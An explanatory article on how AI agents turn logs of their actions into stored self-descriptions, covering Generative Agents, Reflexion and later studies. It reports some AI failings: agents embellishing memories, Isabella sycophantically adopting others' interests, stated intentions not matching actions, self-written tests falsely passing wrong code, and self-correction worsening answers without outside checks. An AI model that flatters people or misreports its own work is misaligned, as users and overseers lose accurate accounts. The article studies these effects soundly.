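# How AI agents distil records of their actions into models of themselves

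## What a reflection loop is and what counts as a self-model

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools or an environment, so that its outputs are actions, such as editing a file or moving a character through a game. Many agents keep a log of their actions and the results. Some also periodically give that log to a language model and ask for general conclusions. Some of these conclusions are about the agent itself, for instance that it tends to overlook a certain kind of case or that its terminal is unreliable. The agent's software stores these conclusions as text and adds them to the model's input the next time it acts.

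*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two early systems of this sort, both from 2023. Generative Agents is a simulated town whose 25 characters reflect on what they observe, and Reflexion is an agent that writes critiques of its own attempts at a task. Later agents go further and rewrite a standing file about their own values and personality. In all of these systems, a model's generalisations about an agent influence that agent's behaviour, whether or not they are true.

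### Why an agent needs a written past

A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers determined during training. Developers then use the model by sending it text and getting text back. An ordinary exchange doesn't change the weights, so the next one starts from the same state. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, call this property statelessness and blame it for agents repeating the same reasoning errors.

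In a chat, a model knows what the user wrote five minutes ago because the software sends the whole conversation again at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, tells them to do this. It adds that the earlier replies in the history need not have come from Claude, and a developer can make them up. The model has no memory of its own to check them against, so the text it receives is its only record of its past. Anthropic also offers a trial feature that keeps the conversation on its servers for a few minutes between requests, but that only changes where the text is stored.

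The context window limits how much text a model can use at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Recent Claude models have windows of up to one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, and an agent that works for weeks will produce more history than any window holds. Some of that history has to be stored outside the window, with a way to choose which parts to bring back into it.

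Plain files are enough for this. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory in which Claude can create, read, edit and delete notes. Claude requests each operation, and the developer's program carries it out. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's system adds an instruction to the prompt telling Claude to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context might disappear at any moment. Before a session ends, Claude writes down what it has finished and what remains. It starts the next session with an empty context window and reads the note. According to Anthropic, its programming agent, Claude Code, starts every session by loading instructions that people wrote and notes that Claude wrote for itself.

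### From a log line to a belief

The cycle that turns a log into beliefs has five steps: record, select, distil, store and reuse. An invented example shows what happens to a single line of the log as it goes through them.

Suppose a coding agent writes small functions and a test program checks them. For its thirty-first task, the agent writes a function that finds the largest number in a list. The function crashes when the test program runs it on an empty list. The agent's software then adds the line "task 31, largest-number function, crashed on empty list" to the log. This line is an episodic record, a stored account of one particular event, and writing it is the *record* step.

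At the end of the day, the software *selects* the records that the model will generalise from. A full log is usually too long, so the software applies a rule, which in this case picks failures. It selects the line from task 31 and two similar ones, from tasks 12 and 27, and leaves out the 28 tasks that went well. The software then sends the three lines to the model and asks for general lessons, and the model writes, "I forget to handle empty inputs." This is the *distil* step, and the sentence is a reflection. It omits the names of the functions and the fact that this happened three times in 31 tasks.

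The software *stores* the sentence in a notes file. A careful design also stores an evidence link, a pointer back to tasks 12, 27 and 31, while a simpler one stores only the sentence. When the agent has to read a spreadsheet the next morning, the software retrieves the sentence and puts it in the prompt, and the model begins its program with a check for an empty spreadsheet. Through this *reuse*, the log line has become a belief, in the thin sense that a general statement now guides action in cases it did not come from. The software then logs the result of the spreadsheet task, and the cycle starts over.

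Du writes the loop as two equations. Slightly condensed, they are:

a(t) = π( x(t), R(M(t), x(t)) )

M(t+1) = U( M(t), e(t) )

Here x(t) is the task or input at step t, M(t) is everything in memory at that step, and R is retrieval, which picks the entries relevant to the task. The model π takes the task and the retrieved entries and produces the action a(t). The new records e(t) cover the input, the action and whatever the environment returned. The update U produces the next memory from the old memory and the new records. The model π has no time index because its weights stay the same, so everything the agent learns between one step and the next must be stored in M.

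In the simplest agent, U just appends e(t) to the log. In an agent that reflects, U selects, distils and stores. Luo and colleagues define the distilling step formally. Reflection on a single attempt is a function that takes one trajectory (the sequence of observations and actions in a session) and a set of evaluation criteria, and returns a short critique. Generalising across attempts takes a batch of similar trajectories and returns a set of rules far shorter than the trajectories combined. These definitions don't specify whether the criteria come from a test or from the model's own opinion, or what threshold makes trajectories "similar". Du distinguishes three ways of making such choices: fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns; the model's own decision, when memory operations are tools it can call; and a policy the model learns through reinforcement learning (training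 by reward).

The two equations depend on each other, and Du thinks this makes memory both powerful and brittle. Actions determine what goes into the memory, and the memory shapes later actions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps. In the example, the agent will now check for empty inputs everywhere, even where they cannot occur, and its log will fill with programs that contain these checks. In a later reflection, the agent could take those programs as proof that it is careful.

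### What counts as a self-model

An agent's self-model is the set of stored statements about the agent and its situation that its software gives back to the model when the agent acts. This definition is functional, in that it depends on what a statement is about and how the software uses it, not on whether the agent is conscious or whether anything in it understands the word "I".

Much of what agents store falls outside the definition of a self-model. Du gives the example of an assistant whose user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. The assistant's memory may then hold the general statement that the user prefers day before month, which is a belief about the user. The same three records would also support "I tend to write dates in the wrong order", which would belong to the self-model. Either statement might fix the dates, but the second could also make the agent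 more hesitant about dates with every other user.

Self-models contain four kinds of statement, and the crash on task 31 could have led to any of them.

| Kind | A sentence the crash might produce | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | "I am a hasty programmer." | Conduct over many unlike tasks, rated by someone else |
| Fault or ability | "I forget to handle empty inputs." | The failure rate on tasks with empty inputs |
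| Situation | "My test program is unreliable." | A check of the test program without the agent |
| Commitment | "I will check for empty inputs before I submit." | Whether later submissions contain the check |

Which of the four the distilling model writes depends at least as much on that model and the wording of the request as on the event. A trait is the broadest claim and the least supported, since three crashes are little evidence about character. Statements about the situation belong in a self-model because they affect behaviour in the same way as statements about ability: an agent with a note that its terminal is broken will avoid the terminal, just as it would if the note were about its own lack of skill. They can also excuse the agent. If the test program is sound, the third sentence in the table leads the agent to ignore the one signal that could correct it. A commitment is neither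 true nor false when the model writes it, and only later conduct shows whether the agent keeps it.

### File, behaviour and disposition

The text in the agent's file may not match the agent's behaviour, and neither may match the disposition of the weights, meaning what the same model would do without the file.

The file influences the agent's behaviour but does not determine it. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that the model treats both the instruction files and its own notes as "context, not enforced configuration". The model is less likely to follow a long file, and if two instructions conflict it may pick one arbitrarily. So an agent whose notes include "I always run the tests" can still skip the tests without any fault in the software. To rule an action out altogether, a user has to install a hook, which is ordinary software that blocks the action whatever the model decides.

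Disposition is harder to observe because no one can read it directly off the weights. The practical method is to run the same model on the same tasks with the memory empty (π when R returns nothing, in the notation above) and compare the results with runs that use the memory. The comparison is only relative, because some prompt always remains and may itself describe the agent.

Suppose the coding agent goes a month without a crash on empty input because the model keeps reading the note and checking. "I forget to handle empty inputs" no longer describes the agent's behaviour, though it still describes the model's disposition. A routine that tidies the notes by comparing them with the recent log would find no support for the sentence and might delete it, and the crashes would then return. Any claim that a self-model is accurate therefore needs to specify whether it means what the agent does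 with its notes or what the model would do without them.

### The psychology behind the vocabulary

Researchers on agent memory took most of their terms from the psychology of human memory. In *Episodic Memory* (2002), Tulving looks back on the distinction he drew in 1972 between episodic memory, for events a person has experienced, and semantic memory, for general facts. Du uses the terms in the same way, so the three date corrections are episodic and the preference inferred from them is semantic. Tulving's original claim was modest, since he wrote in 1972 that he spoke of two stores "primarily for the convenience of communication" (quoted in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*).

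An agent's log records what happened, where and when, which fits that early sense of episodic memory but not the later one. By 2002 Tulving held that episodic memory needs three things: a self, a sense of subjective time, and autonoetic awareness, the experience of going back to an event as part of one's own past. He came to think that knowing what happened, where and when was not enough even in people, who can know that an event occurred without remembering it and may give the same answer in a memory test either way. As far as anyone can show, an agent that writes "I remember failing this task" has only read a record of the failure.

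A second borrowed idea is consolidation, the gradual change by which recent memories become lasting knowledge. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argued that the brain needs two learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new event quickly, and the neocortex then learns it slowly, changing its connections a little each time the hippocampus reinstates the event. Mixing new material with old in this way lets the neocortex pick up what many experiences have in common without destroying what it has already learned. In some people, consolidation seems to take 15 years or more.

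An agent's log and notes file resemble the hippocampus and neocortex only in limited ways. In the account of McClelland and colleagues, knowledge ends up in the same circuits that carry out the task. An agent's consolidation changes no connections. It produces more text, which has to fit in the context window alongside everything else and which the model may ignore. Consolidation in the brain is also slow, whereas one call to a model can turn three crashes, or even one, into a general rule the same day. Unlike a brain's knowledge, the notes can also be transferred, so a developer may load last month's file into a newer model with different faults.

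People with amnesia provide the closest human parallel to a stored self-model. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, describes D.B., a 79-year-old man who could not recall anything he had ever done, because a cardiac arrest had starved his brain of oxygen. Klein and colleagues twice asked D.B. to judge how well a list of personality traits described him, and asked his daughter to rate him on the same list. His two sets of answers were consistent with each other and with hers, although he no longer knew the year of his birth and could not rate his daughter's traits accurately. Klein concludes that people store general knowledge of their own traits separately from memories of the events behind it. An agent is in a similar position when its developer has deleted the log and kept the notes.

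Two other patients show what may happen to such knowledge when the person changes. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews both cases. K.C. lost all his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident that also altered his personality. More than ten years later, his ratings of himself matched his mother's view of him as he was then, not as he had been before the accident. K.R., who had Alzheimer's disease, described herself as she used to be, while her daughter and her caregiver both saw someone different. Her self-knowledge was intact in a way, but it had stopped updating. A notes file that nobody revises carries the same risk. The evidence is mixed, though. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) reports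 that another patient, S.G., was less certain of his own traits.

Juskenaite and colleagues also doubt that D.B. was consulting stored knowledge. He may have imagined a situation, noticed how he was inclined to act in it, and inferred the trait from that. The same doubt applies to an agent that describes itself as careful, since its answer could come from its notes or its weights. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest testing patients soon after a change of personality, before new self-knowledge has had time to form, but they knew of no study that had done so. An experimenter can test an agent by deleting its notes and asking again.

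## How Generative Agents turn observations into beliefs about themselves

The simulated town of Smallville has a cafe, a college, a pharmacy and 25 inhabitants. Park, Morris and colleagues built it for *Generative Agents* (2023) to see whether a language model could play characters who behave believably over days, not just in a single scene. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. Running the town for two game days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model calls.

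The researchers wrote one paragraph to start each character. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, loves his family very much, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The software splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory. On the first morning, everything stored about the agent therefore comes from a person, while the model generates later statements.

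### The memory stream and the retrieval score

The software keeps one long list for each agent, called the memory stream. Each entry contains a sentence, the time it was created and the time the software last retrieved it. The most basic entries are observations, which cover the agent's own actions, the actions of others nearby and the state of objects. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the cafe, might collect observations that Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries, that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test, and that the refrigerator is empty.

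At each time step, the model writes a sentence stating what Isabella is doing, and the software translates it into movement on the map. The record of her actions is therefore text the model wrote while playing her, and the model later reads it as evidence about her.

How an agent describes itself depends heavily on which memories the model is given. When Park and colleagues summarised all of Isabella's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, the model gave a vague answer about collaborations, cleanliness and organisation. When they gave it only selected memories, it answered that she loved making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

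The software selects memories by giving each one a score with three parts. *Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10. The software asks the model for this number when it stores the memory, giving brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave a 2 to cleaning up a room and an 8 to asking a crush out on a date. *Recency* starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. *Relevance* measures how close the memory is to a query, a sentence about whatever the agent is dealing with. The software turns both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings) and computes the cosine of the angle between them.

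The three parts have different ranges, so the software rescales each of them across the agent's memories before adding them up:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

score = recency + importance + relevance

The full formula has a weight in front of each part, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

In this example, Klaus Mueller, a sociology student in the town, has only three memories, and the query is "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?" The events below come from Park and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

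| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Raw recency | Raw importance | Raw relevance | Rescaled, in the same order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus is reading a book on gentrification | 2 | 0.990 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 + 0.60 + 1.00 | 2.56 |
| Klaus is talking to a librarian about his research | 30 | 0.860 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.83 | 1.83 |
| A desk at the library is unoccupied | 1 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |

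The software adds memories to the prompt from the top of this ranking until no more fit. If only two fit, the prompt will include the memories about the book and the librarian but not the one about the empty desk.

Rescaling gives recency a larger effect than the slow decay would alone. At a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, a memory takes about 138 hours, or nearly six days, to lose half its recency, so the raw value stays above 0.78 over a two-day simulation. Rescaling stretches that narrow range to run from 0 to 1. In the table, yesterday's talk with the librarian therefore scores 0 for recency, although its raw value is only 0.135 below the highest.

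The recency clock also restarts whenever the software retrieves a memory. A memory that has helped to answer one question about Klaus's character is therefore more likely to be used for the next, while a contradictory memory that isn't retrieved has a recency score that keeps falling. The importance rating, by contrast, never changes. *MEMOIR* (2026) criticises this and proposes a memory system that keeps adjusting the importance of its entries. If Klaus skips dinner once to stay at the library, the model may rate the event a 2, and the rating will stay at 2 even if skipping dinner becomes a habit.

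According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that rely on retrieval nevertheless still use the formula. Some developers copy only part of it. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a software library for simulations, keeps the rescaling and the figure of 0.995 but counts age from a memory's creation and has no relevance term yet.

### When and how an agent reflects

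An agent in Smallville reflects once the importance ratings of its latest events add up to more than 150. Suppose the count restarts after each reflection, and Klaus has since stored 60 routine events rated 2 and four conversations rated 6. The total is 120 + 24 = 144. Then Maria Lopez invites him to the Valentine's Day party, the model rates the invitation an 8, and the new total of 152 sets off a reflection. It would take 76 routine events, or 19 events rated as highly as the invitation, to exceed 150.

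The agents reflected two or three times a day. The threshold makes them reflect more often during eventful periods than quiet ones, but the timing also depends on how high the model's importance ratings tend to be. LangChain, a popular library for building agents, uses the same trigger in its *GenerativeAgentMemory* component.

Reflection takes two requests to the model, with a search in between. The software first sends the 100 most recent records in the memory stream and asks for the three "most salient high-level questions" about their subjects that can be answered from the records. For Klaus, the questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is. The software then uses each question as a query, retrieves the memories that score highest for it, and numbers them. The retrieved memories may be older than the 100 records that led to the question.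 In the second request, the software sends the model the numbered list, asks, "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?", and tells it to cite the numbers of the statements behind each insight.

One of the results was that Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The software stores this sentence in the memory stream with pointers to the four numbered memories. These pointers are evidence links in the sense used above. If the model always produces five insights for each of the three questions, one round yields 15 reflections, and two or three rounds a day yield 30 to 45.

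Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, treat both requests as forms of summarisation. On their reading, the three questions are an extreme summary of 100 records, and the insights are a summary with citations. The beliefs an agent forms therefore depend heavily on the questions. If 100 records contain one lapse by Klaus and 99 ordinary events, the request for the three most salient topics may miss the lapse, in which case that round is unlikely to produce a belief about it. The request for insights also always asks for five, whether or not the evidence supports that many.

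### Klaus Mueller's "self-notion"

The software stores reflections in the same list as observations, so it can retrieve them for the next reflection. Park and colleagues draw the result as a tree. The leaves are observations of Klaus reading, writing and talking about his work. The nodes above them are reflections, which become more abstract towards the top. The top node is what the paper calls Klaus's "self-notion", that he is highly dedicated to his research.

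The four statements cited for the insight about gentrification support it less firmly than they appear to, because they are not all observations. Statement 1 records that Klaus is writing a research paper, but statement 2, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, is one of his earlier reflections, as Park and colleagues point out. The numbered list doesn't mark the difference, so the model treats its own earlier interpretation as a fact on a par with an event. To find out how many events support the insight at the top of the tree, a reader has to follow the pointers down to the observations at the leaves.

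Even the observations at the leaves of the tree are weak evidence for a trait, since they cover only two days in which the model was playing a student with a paper to write. The reflections may describe that performance correctly, but they would not help much in predicting what the same model would do in another role.

Generative Agents prompts the model in the third person throughout. It gives the model statements about Klaus Mueller and asks about "the subjects in the statements", without ever telling the model that it is Klaus or that the memories are its own. The same prompt therefore produces both "Klaus is dedicated to his research" and a judgement about Maria, and only the name in the sentence determines whether it belongs to Klaus's self-model. The model judges Klaus as it judges his neighbours, from descriptions of what they did. It has more information about Klaus, because his stream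 also contains his plans and earlier reflections, but it has no other evidence of his character.

An agent can also combine beliefs about itself with beliefs about others. Park and colleagues asked Klaus which of his acquaintances he would choose to spend an hour with. With observations alone, he chose Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because they met most often, though only in passing. With reflections as well, he chose Maria. The software could now retrieve the statements that Klaus is passionate about research and that Maria works hard on her own research, and the model could connect them.

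### The summary description as a working self-model

A reflection affects behaviour only when the software retrieves it, which may rarely happen. The model far more often receives a paragraph that Park and colleagues call the agent's summary description, which serves as the agent's working self-model in Smallville.

The software builds a summary description of each agent from three fixed queries. For Eddy Lin, a music student, they are "Eddy Lin's core characteristics", "Eddy Lin's current daily occupation" and "Eddy Lin's feeling about his recent progress in life". For each query, the software retrieves the highest-scoring memories and prompts the model to summarise them. For the first query, for example, it prompts the model to describe Eddy's core characteristics based on the retrieved statements. The software puts the three summaries after the agent's name, age and innate traits ("friendly,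 outgoing, hospitable" for Eddy), saves the paragraph, and rebuilds it at regular intervals.

Each of the three summaries matches a kind of statement in the earlier table. The first describes traits, the second describes the situation, and the third is a self-assessment that can become a commitment. All three can change as the memory stream grows, but the name, age and innate traits stay as the researchers wrote them. Eddy's description would therefore still include the word "friendly" however rudely he behaved.

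From then on, the paragraph appears at the top of the prompts in which the model plans the character's day, decides whether to react to something, writes dialogue, and picks a place to go. Eddy, for example, was described as excited about his new composition and wanting to spend more hours on it in the coming days. The plan that the model wrote from this description set aside 1 to 5 in the afternoon for the composition. If Eddy follows the plan, the new records will support the description that led to them, as with the coding agent's checks for empty inputs.

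People can also write to an agent's self-model. A user can direct an agent by speaking as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the words as an instruction. When a user told an agent named John in this way that he would run against Sam Moore in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son, although nothing in his earlier experience had led to the decision.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has students run a cafe with three characters in a variant of Smallville. Every prompt includes a fixed description of the character's personality, which experience can add to but not replace. Two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, start with matching personalities and work under the same moody manager. The only difference is that Dolores's retrieval score has a fourth term for emotional charge, which favours negative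 memories by a factor of 1.5. Since reflections draw on retrieved memories, this bias could also affect what Dolores concludes about herself. The book warns that changing one word in a description or slightly adjusting the weighting can alter how an agent acts and reflects, but it gives no figures for either effect.

### What the interviews measured

Park and colleagues tested their design by interviewing the agents at the end of the second day. The interviews had 25 questions in five groups: self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises, and reflections. The self-knowledge group included "Give an introduction of yourself", and the reflections group included a question about whom the agent would like to spend time with.

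Each question got five answers. One came from the complete agent, and three came from versions with restricted access to memory: one without reflections, one without reflections or plans, and one without any of the memory stream. The fifth came from a person hired online, who had watched a replay of the character's life and answered in its voice. One hundred raters, also recruited online, each watched a replay of one character's life and had access to its full memory stream. For one question from each group, they then ranked the five answers by believability.

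The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for games with many players that resembles the ratings of chess players.

| Who answered | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Complete agent | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections and plans | 25.64 |
| Hired person | 22.95 |
| Without any stored memory | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. Under TrueSkill's default settings, the three-point gap between the first two rows means that raters would prefer the complete agent's answer about seven times in ten. The hired people set a low standard for comparison, and Park and colleagues do not claim that their agents outperform a skilled human writer.

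Maria's answers about what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday illustrate what the raters may have liked. The version of Maria without reflections said she didn't know what he liked, although the two had talked many times. The complete version suggested books or software for composing, because he was interested in mathematical music composition. The second answer is more useful and sounds more like a friend. But a confident answer can be wrong, and ranking answers by believability doesn't penalise errors that sound plausible.

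Generative Agents reports no check of whether agents' statements about themselves, such as "I am dedicated to my research", were true. This is a serious gap in its evidence about self-beliefs. Park and colleagues did check some other claims. They found that 6 of 453 answers about which other agents a character knew were made up, and that every agent that claimed to know about the party or the election had really heard of it. The paper also combines all five groups of questions into one rating per condition, so the published scores don't show whether reflections improved the agents' answers about themselves or only their answers about other people.

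The comparison is also limited because all the agents lived through the two days with reflection switched on, and the researchers withheld the reflections only for the interview. They did this because separate runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. They expect this design to understate the value of reflection, since even the restricted versions could draw on experiences that reflections had helped to shape. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Du writes that agents without reflection sank into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours. That would be strong evidence that reflection keeps behaviour coherent, but Park and colleagues never ran agents without reflection.

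### Embellished memories and borrowed interests

The agents seldom invented experiences, but they often failed to recall things or added details to what they remembered. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor and added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, because the model had filled a gap with its general knowledge about the economist of the same name. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure there would be a party, because the software had retrieved his plan without the memory of hearing about the party.

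The agents' stated intentions poorly predicted what they did. Twelve agents received an invitation to the party and five came. Of the seven who did not come, three mentioned other obligations. The other four said in an interview that they were interested in going, but they had made no plan to go.

The flaw most relevant to self-models appeared in Isabella. While she was organising the party, other agents kept suggesting ideas that didn't fit her character, such as a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, but she rarely said no. Park and colleagues report that the interests of others shaped her own over time. When asked whether she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!"

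Generative Agents suggests that instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, may also make its agents polite and cooperative. The architecture could turn this politeness into a trait. Each friendly reply to a suggestion goes into the memory stream as something that the agent Isabella did. When the software next looks for her core characteristics, it may find several conversations about Shakespeare, and the model that summarises them may then write that she is interested in literature. That interest then appears at the top of her prompts.

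A simpler explanation may be that the interviewer asked a leading question. A model that agrees with other characters' suggestions may agree with the interviewer's too, whatever the memory stream contains. Deleting the memories of the suggestions and asking again, as in the test described earlier, would help to decide between the two explanations, but Park and colleagues don't report doing this.

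Klaus's interview raises the same doubt. When asked about his interests, he talked about writing and his research on gentrification. When asked later what inspired him most, he listed local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature, and praised Abigail's art project and Jennifer Moore's passion for art. Different questions retrieve different memories, and many of Klaus's memories are of conversations about other people's work. The third-person format may make it easier to confuse other people's enthusiasms with his, because those that came up in conversations with him are listed alongside his own.

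### Later tests of the components

Researchers have since tested parts of the design with newer models, though on tasks very different from the Smallville interviews. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) used the retrieval score, without reflection, to decide what a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 should keep in a limited prompt. It changed the weights to 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance, and counted how many times the agent repeated an identical action. On the eight tasks that every method completed, the score had no statistically significant advantage over any of four alternatives, one of which simply favoured the newest material. With only eight tasks and one run of each, the comparison could easily have missed a real advantage. Rating importance more than doubled the number of model calls, adding 285 to the 198 the agent made for the work itself.

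Tests on other systems have shown a clearer benefit from reflection. *HeLa-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system whose version of reflection finds memories with many links to others and distils them into general knowledge. Without this module, the system's score on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, fell from 34.74% to 29.87%. Unlike the believability ranking, LoCoMo measures whether answers are correct. But its questions are about what people said in the conversations, so a module that improves the score may not produce accurate statements about the agent.

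Such an improvement might also come from having more text in the prompt, whatever its content. *AEL* (2026) tested this possibility with an agent that trades shares, using the Sharpe ratio, which divides returns above a safe investment by their volatility. The agent reached 2.13 with its own reflections and 1.68 with memory but no reflections. With reflections from other periods of the same run, which kept the length and style but no longer fitted the circumstances, it reached 1.54. The paper calls this marginally better than memory alone, but it is lower, which suggests that reflections about the wrong circumstances may be worse than none. The reflections described the state of the market and the reliability of the agent's tools, so they were beliefs about its situation rather than its character.

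## How Reflexion turns failed attempts into self-critique

Agents in Smallville have no successes or failures to reflect on, but Reflexion, the other early system from 2023, works on tasks that an agent can fail. The agent attempts a task and finds out whether it succeeded. If it failed, it writes a few sentences about what went wrong and tries again with those sentences in its prompt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) calls this verbal reinforcement. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it doesn't change the model's weights.

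### Attempt, score, diagnosis, retry

Reflexion has three components. The *actor* is a language model that makes the attempt, for instance by choosing actions in a simulated house. The *evaluator* scores the attempt, usually as a plain pass or fail, and may be a test program, a hand-written rule or another call to a model. The *self-reflection model* reads the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a diagnosis with a plan for the next attempt. One round looks like this:

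attempt(t) = actor(task, memory)

score(t) = evaluator(attempt(t))

reflection(t) = self-reflection model(attempt(t), score(t), memory)

new memory = the latest Ω entries of memory + reflection(t)

The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the attempts run out. Shinn and colleagues usually set Ω, the number of reflections kept, between 1 and 3 so that the prompt would fit the short context windows of the time. With so few reflections, the software puts all of them in the prompt and doesn't need a retrieval score like the one in Smallville.

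A pass or fail result carries very little information. If an agent took 30 actions and failed, the self-reflection model has to work out which of them was the mistake, using only the log and its general knowledge. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem credit assignment. The software stores the model's diagnosis without checking it against the log. The next score is at best an indirect check, since an agent can succeed despite a wrong diagnosis or fail despite a right one.

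### A pan the agent never picked up

Many of the experiments took place in ALFWorld, a set of simulated households that an agent explores by typing commands. In one task, the agent has to clean a pan and put it on the countertop. It tries to take the pan from a stove burner, and ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens", its standard message for an impossible action. The agent carries on as if it were holding the pan, tries to clean it in the sink, and gets the same message.

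Shinn and colleagues found that agents often assumed they had an object, took many further actions on that assumption, and never traced the trouble back to its source. Their evaluator was a simple rule that stopped an attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. After one such failure, the self-reflection model wrote that the agent had tried to pick up the pan from a burner but the pan wasn't there. The software reset the house and added this sentence to the prompt. On the next attempt, the agent took the pan from another burner and finished the task.

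Later agents have made the same mistake. *ReflAct* (2025) describes one that had to boil lead in a simulated laboratory. It found the lead, then acted as though it had already picked it up. The agent succeeded when the researchers had it reflect on its current state and goal during the task instead of after a failed attempt.

Reflexion produces a very different self-model from Klaus Mueller's. It is written in the first person and mostly describes faults, with phrases such as "I was stuck in a loop" and "I should have". It also contains commitments ("In the next trial, I will go to desk 1") and facts about the situation, such as where the pan was. It includes few traits because the model is prompted to write a new plan rather than describe the agent.

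A Reflexion agent uses its reflections only for the task on which it wrote them, and when the memory limit Ω is 3, the fourth reflection pushes out the first. An agent that makes the same mistake in 20 different houses, wrongly assuming it is holding something, can therefore write 20 separate diagnoses without ever concluding that it tends to make this mistake. Later systems carry lessons from one task to another, but Reflexion's narrower memory has the advantage that a false diagnosis can damage only one task.

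### What the 2023 experiments found

With the hand-written rule as evaluator, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 retries. A version without reflections used the same rule and also started afresh on each attempt, but it stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished 22 percentage points behind. Since both versions could retry, extra attempts alone don't explain the gap.

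Shinn and colleagues tested whether a written reflection helps more than the record of a failed attempt alone. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and gave the actor the relevant passages so that only its reasoning could go wrong. One version also received its last failed attempt. Another received both the attempt and a written reflection on it, and scored 8 points higher. The reflection thus seemed to add something that the raw record lacked, although the gain amounts to about eight answers.

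The best-known result came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. GPT-4 solved 80% of them without Reflexion and 91% with it. The agent wrote up to six tests of its own for each problem, ran its code against them, and reflected on any failures, without seeing the official tests during the loop.

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop, using GPT-4 and 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust, another programming language.

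| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflections without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflections | 60% |
| Tests and reflections | 68% |

Reflection without tests did worse than no reflection. An agent that can't tell whether its code works may try to fix code that was already right. Running the tests without writing a diagnosis brought no gain, which suggests that the two parts help only when used together. But each 8-point difference in the table represents four problems, so this experiment alone isn't enough to establish the pattern.

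Self-written tests can also mislead an agent. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77% and plain GPT-4 scored 80%. Shinn and colleagues traced the lower score to false passes, where wrong code passes the agent's own tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the solutions that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. A false pass ends the loop, so the agent submits the faulty code without writing a reflection.

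False failures were much more common. Of the code that failed the agent's own tests, 40% was correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues consider this the less harmful error, because the model may identify the test as wrong and leave the code alone. But it is worse for the self-model, because the software prompts the model to explain a fault that the code doesn't have.

Reflexion made almost no difference on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent searches for products that match a customer's request. An early version of the paper reports that over four attempts at 100 tasks, the success rate rose from 33% to 35% with reflections and from 33% to 34% without them. Shinn and colleagues stopped the runs because the reflections weren't helpful. They suspected that success depended mainly on the quality of the shop's search engine, which the agent's reflections couldn't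 improve.

### How much of the gain comes from the evaluator

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several reported successes of self-correction, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, depended on telling the software which answers were correct. They had models answer questions, review their answers and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the software stopped this process as soon as an answer matched the official one. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

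| Model and test | First answer | After review, with official answers | After two rounds of review, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

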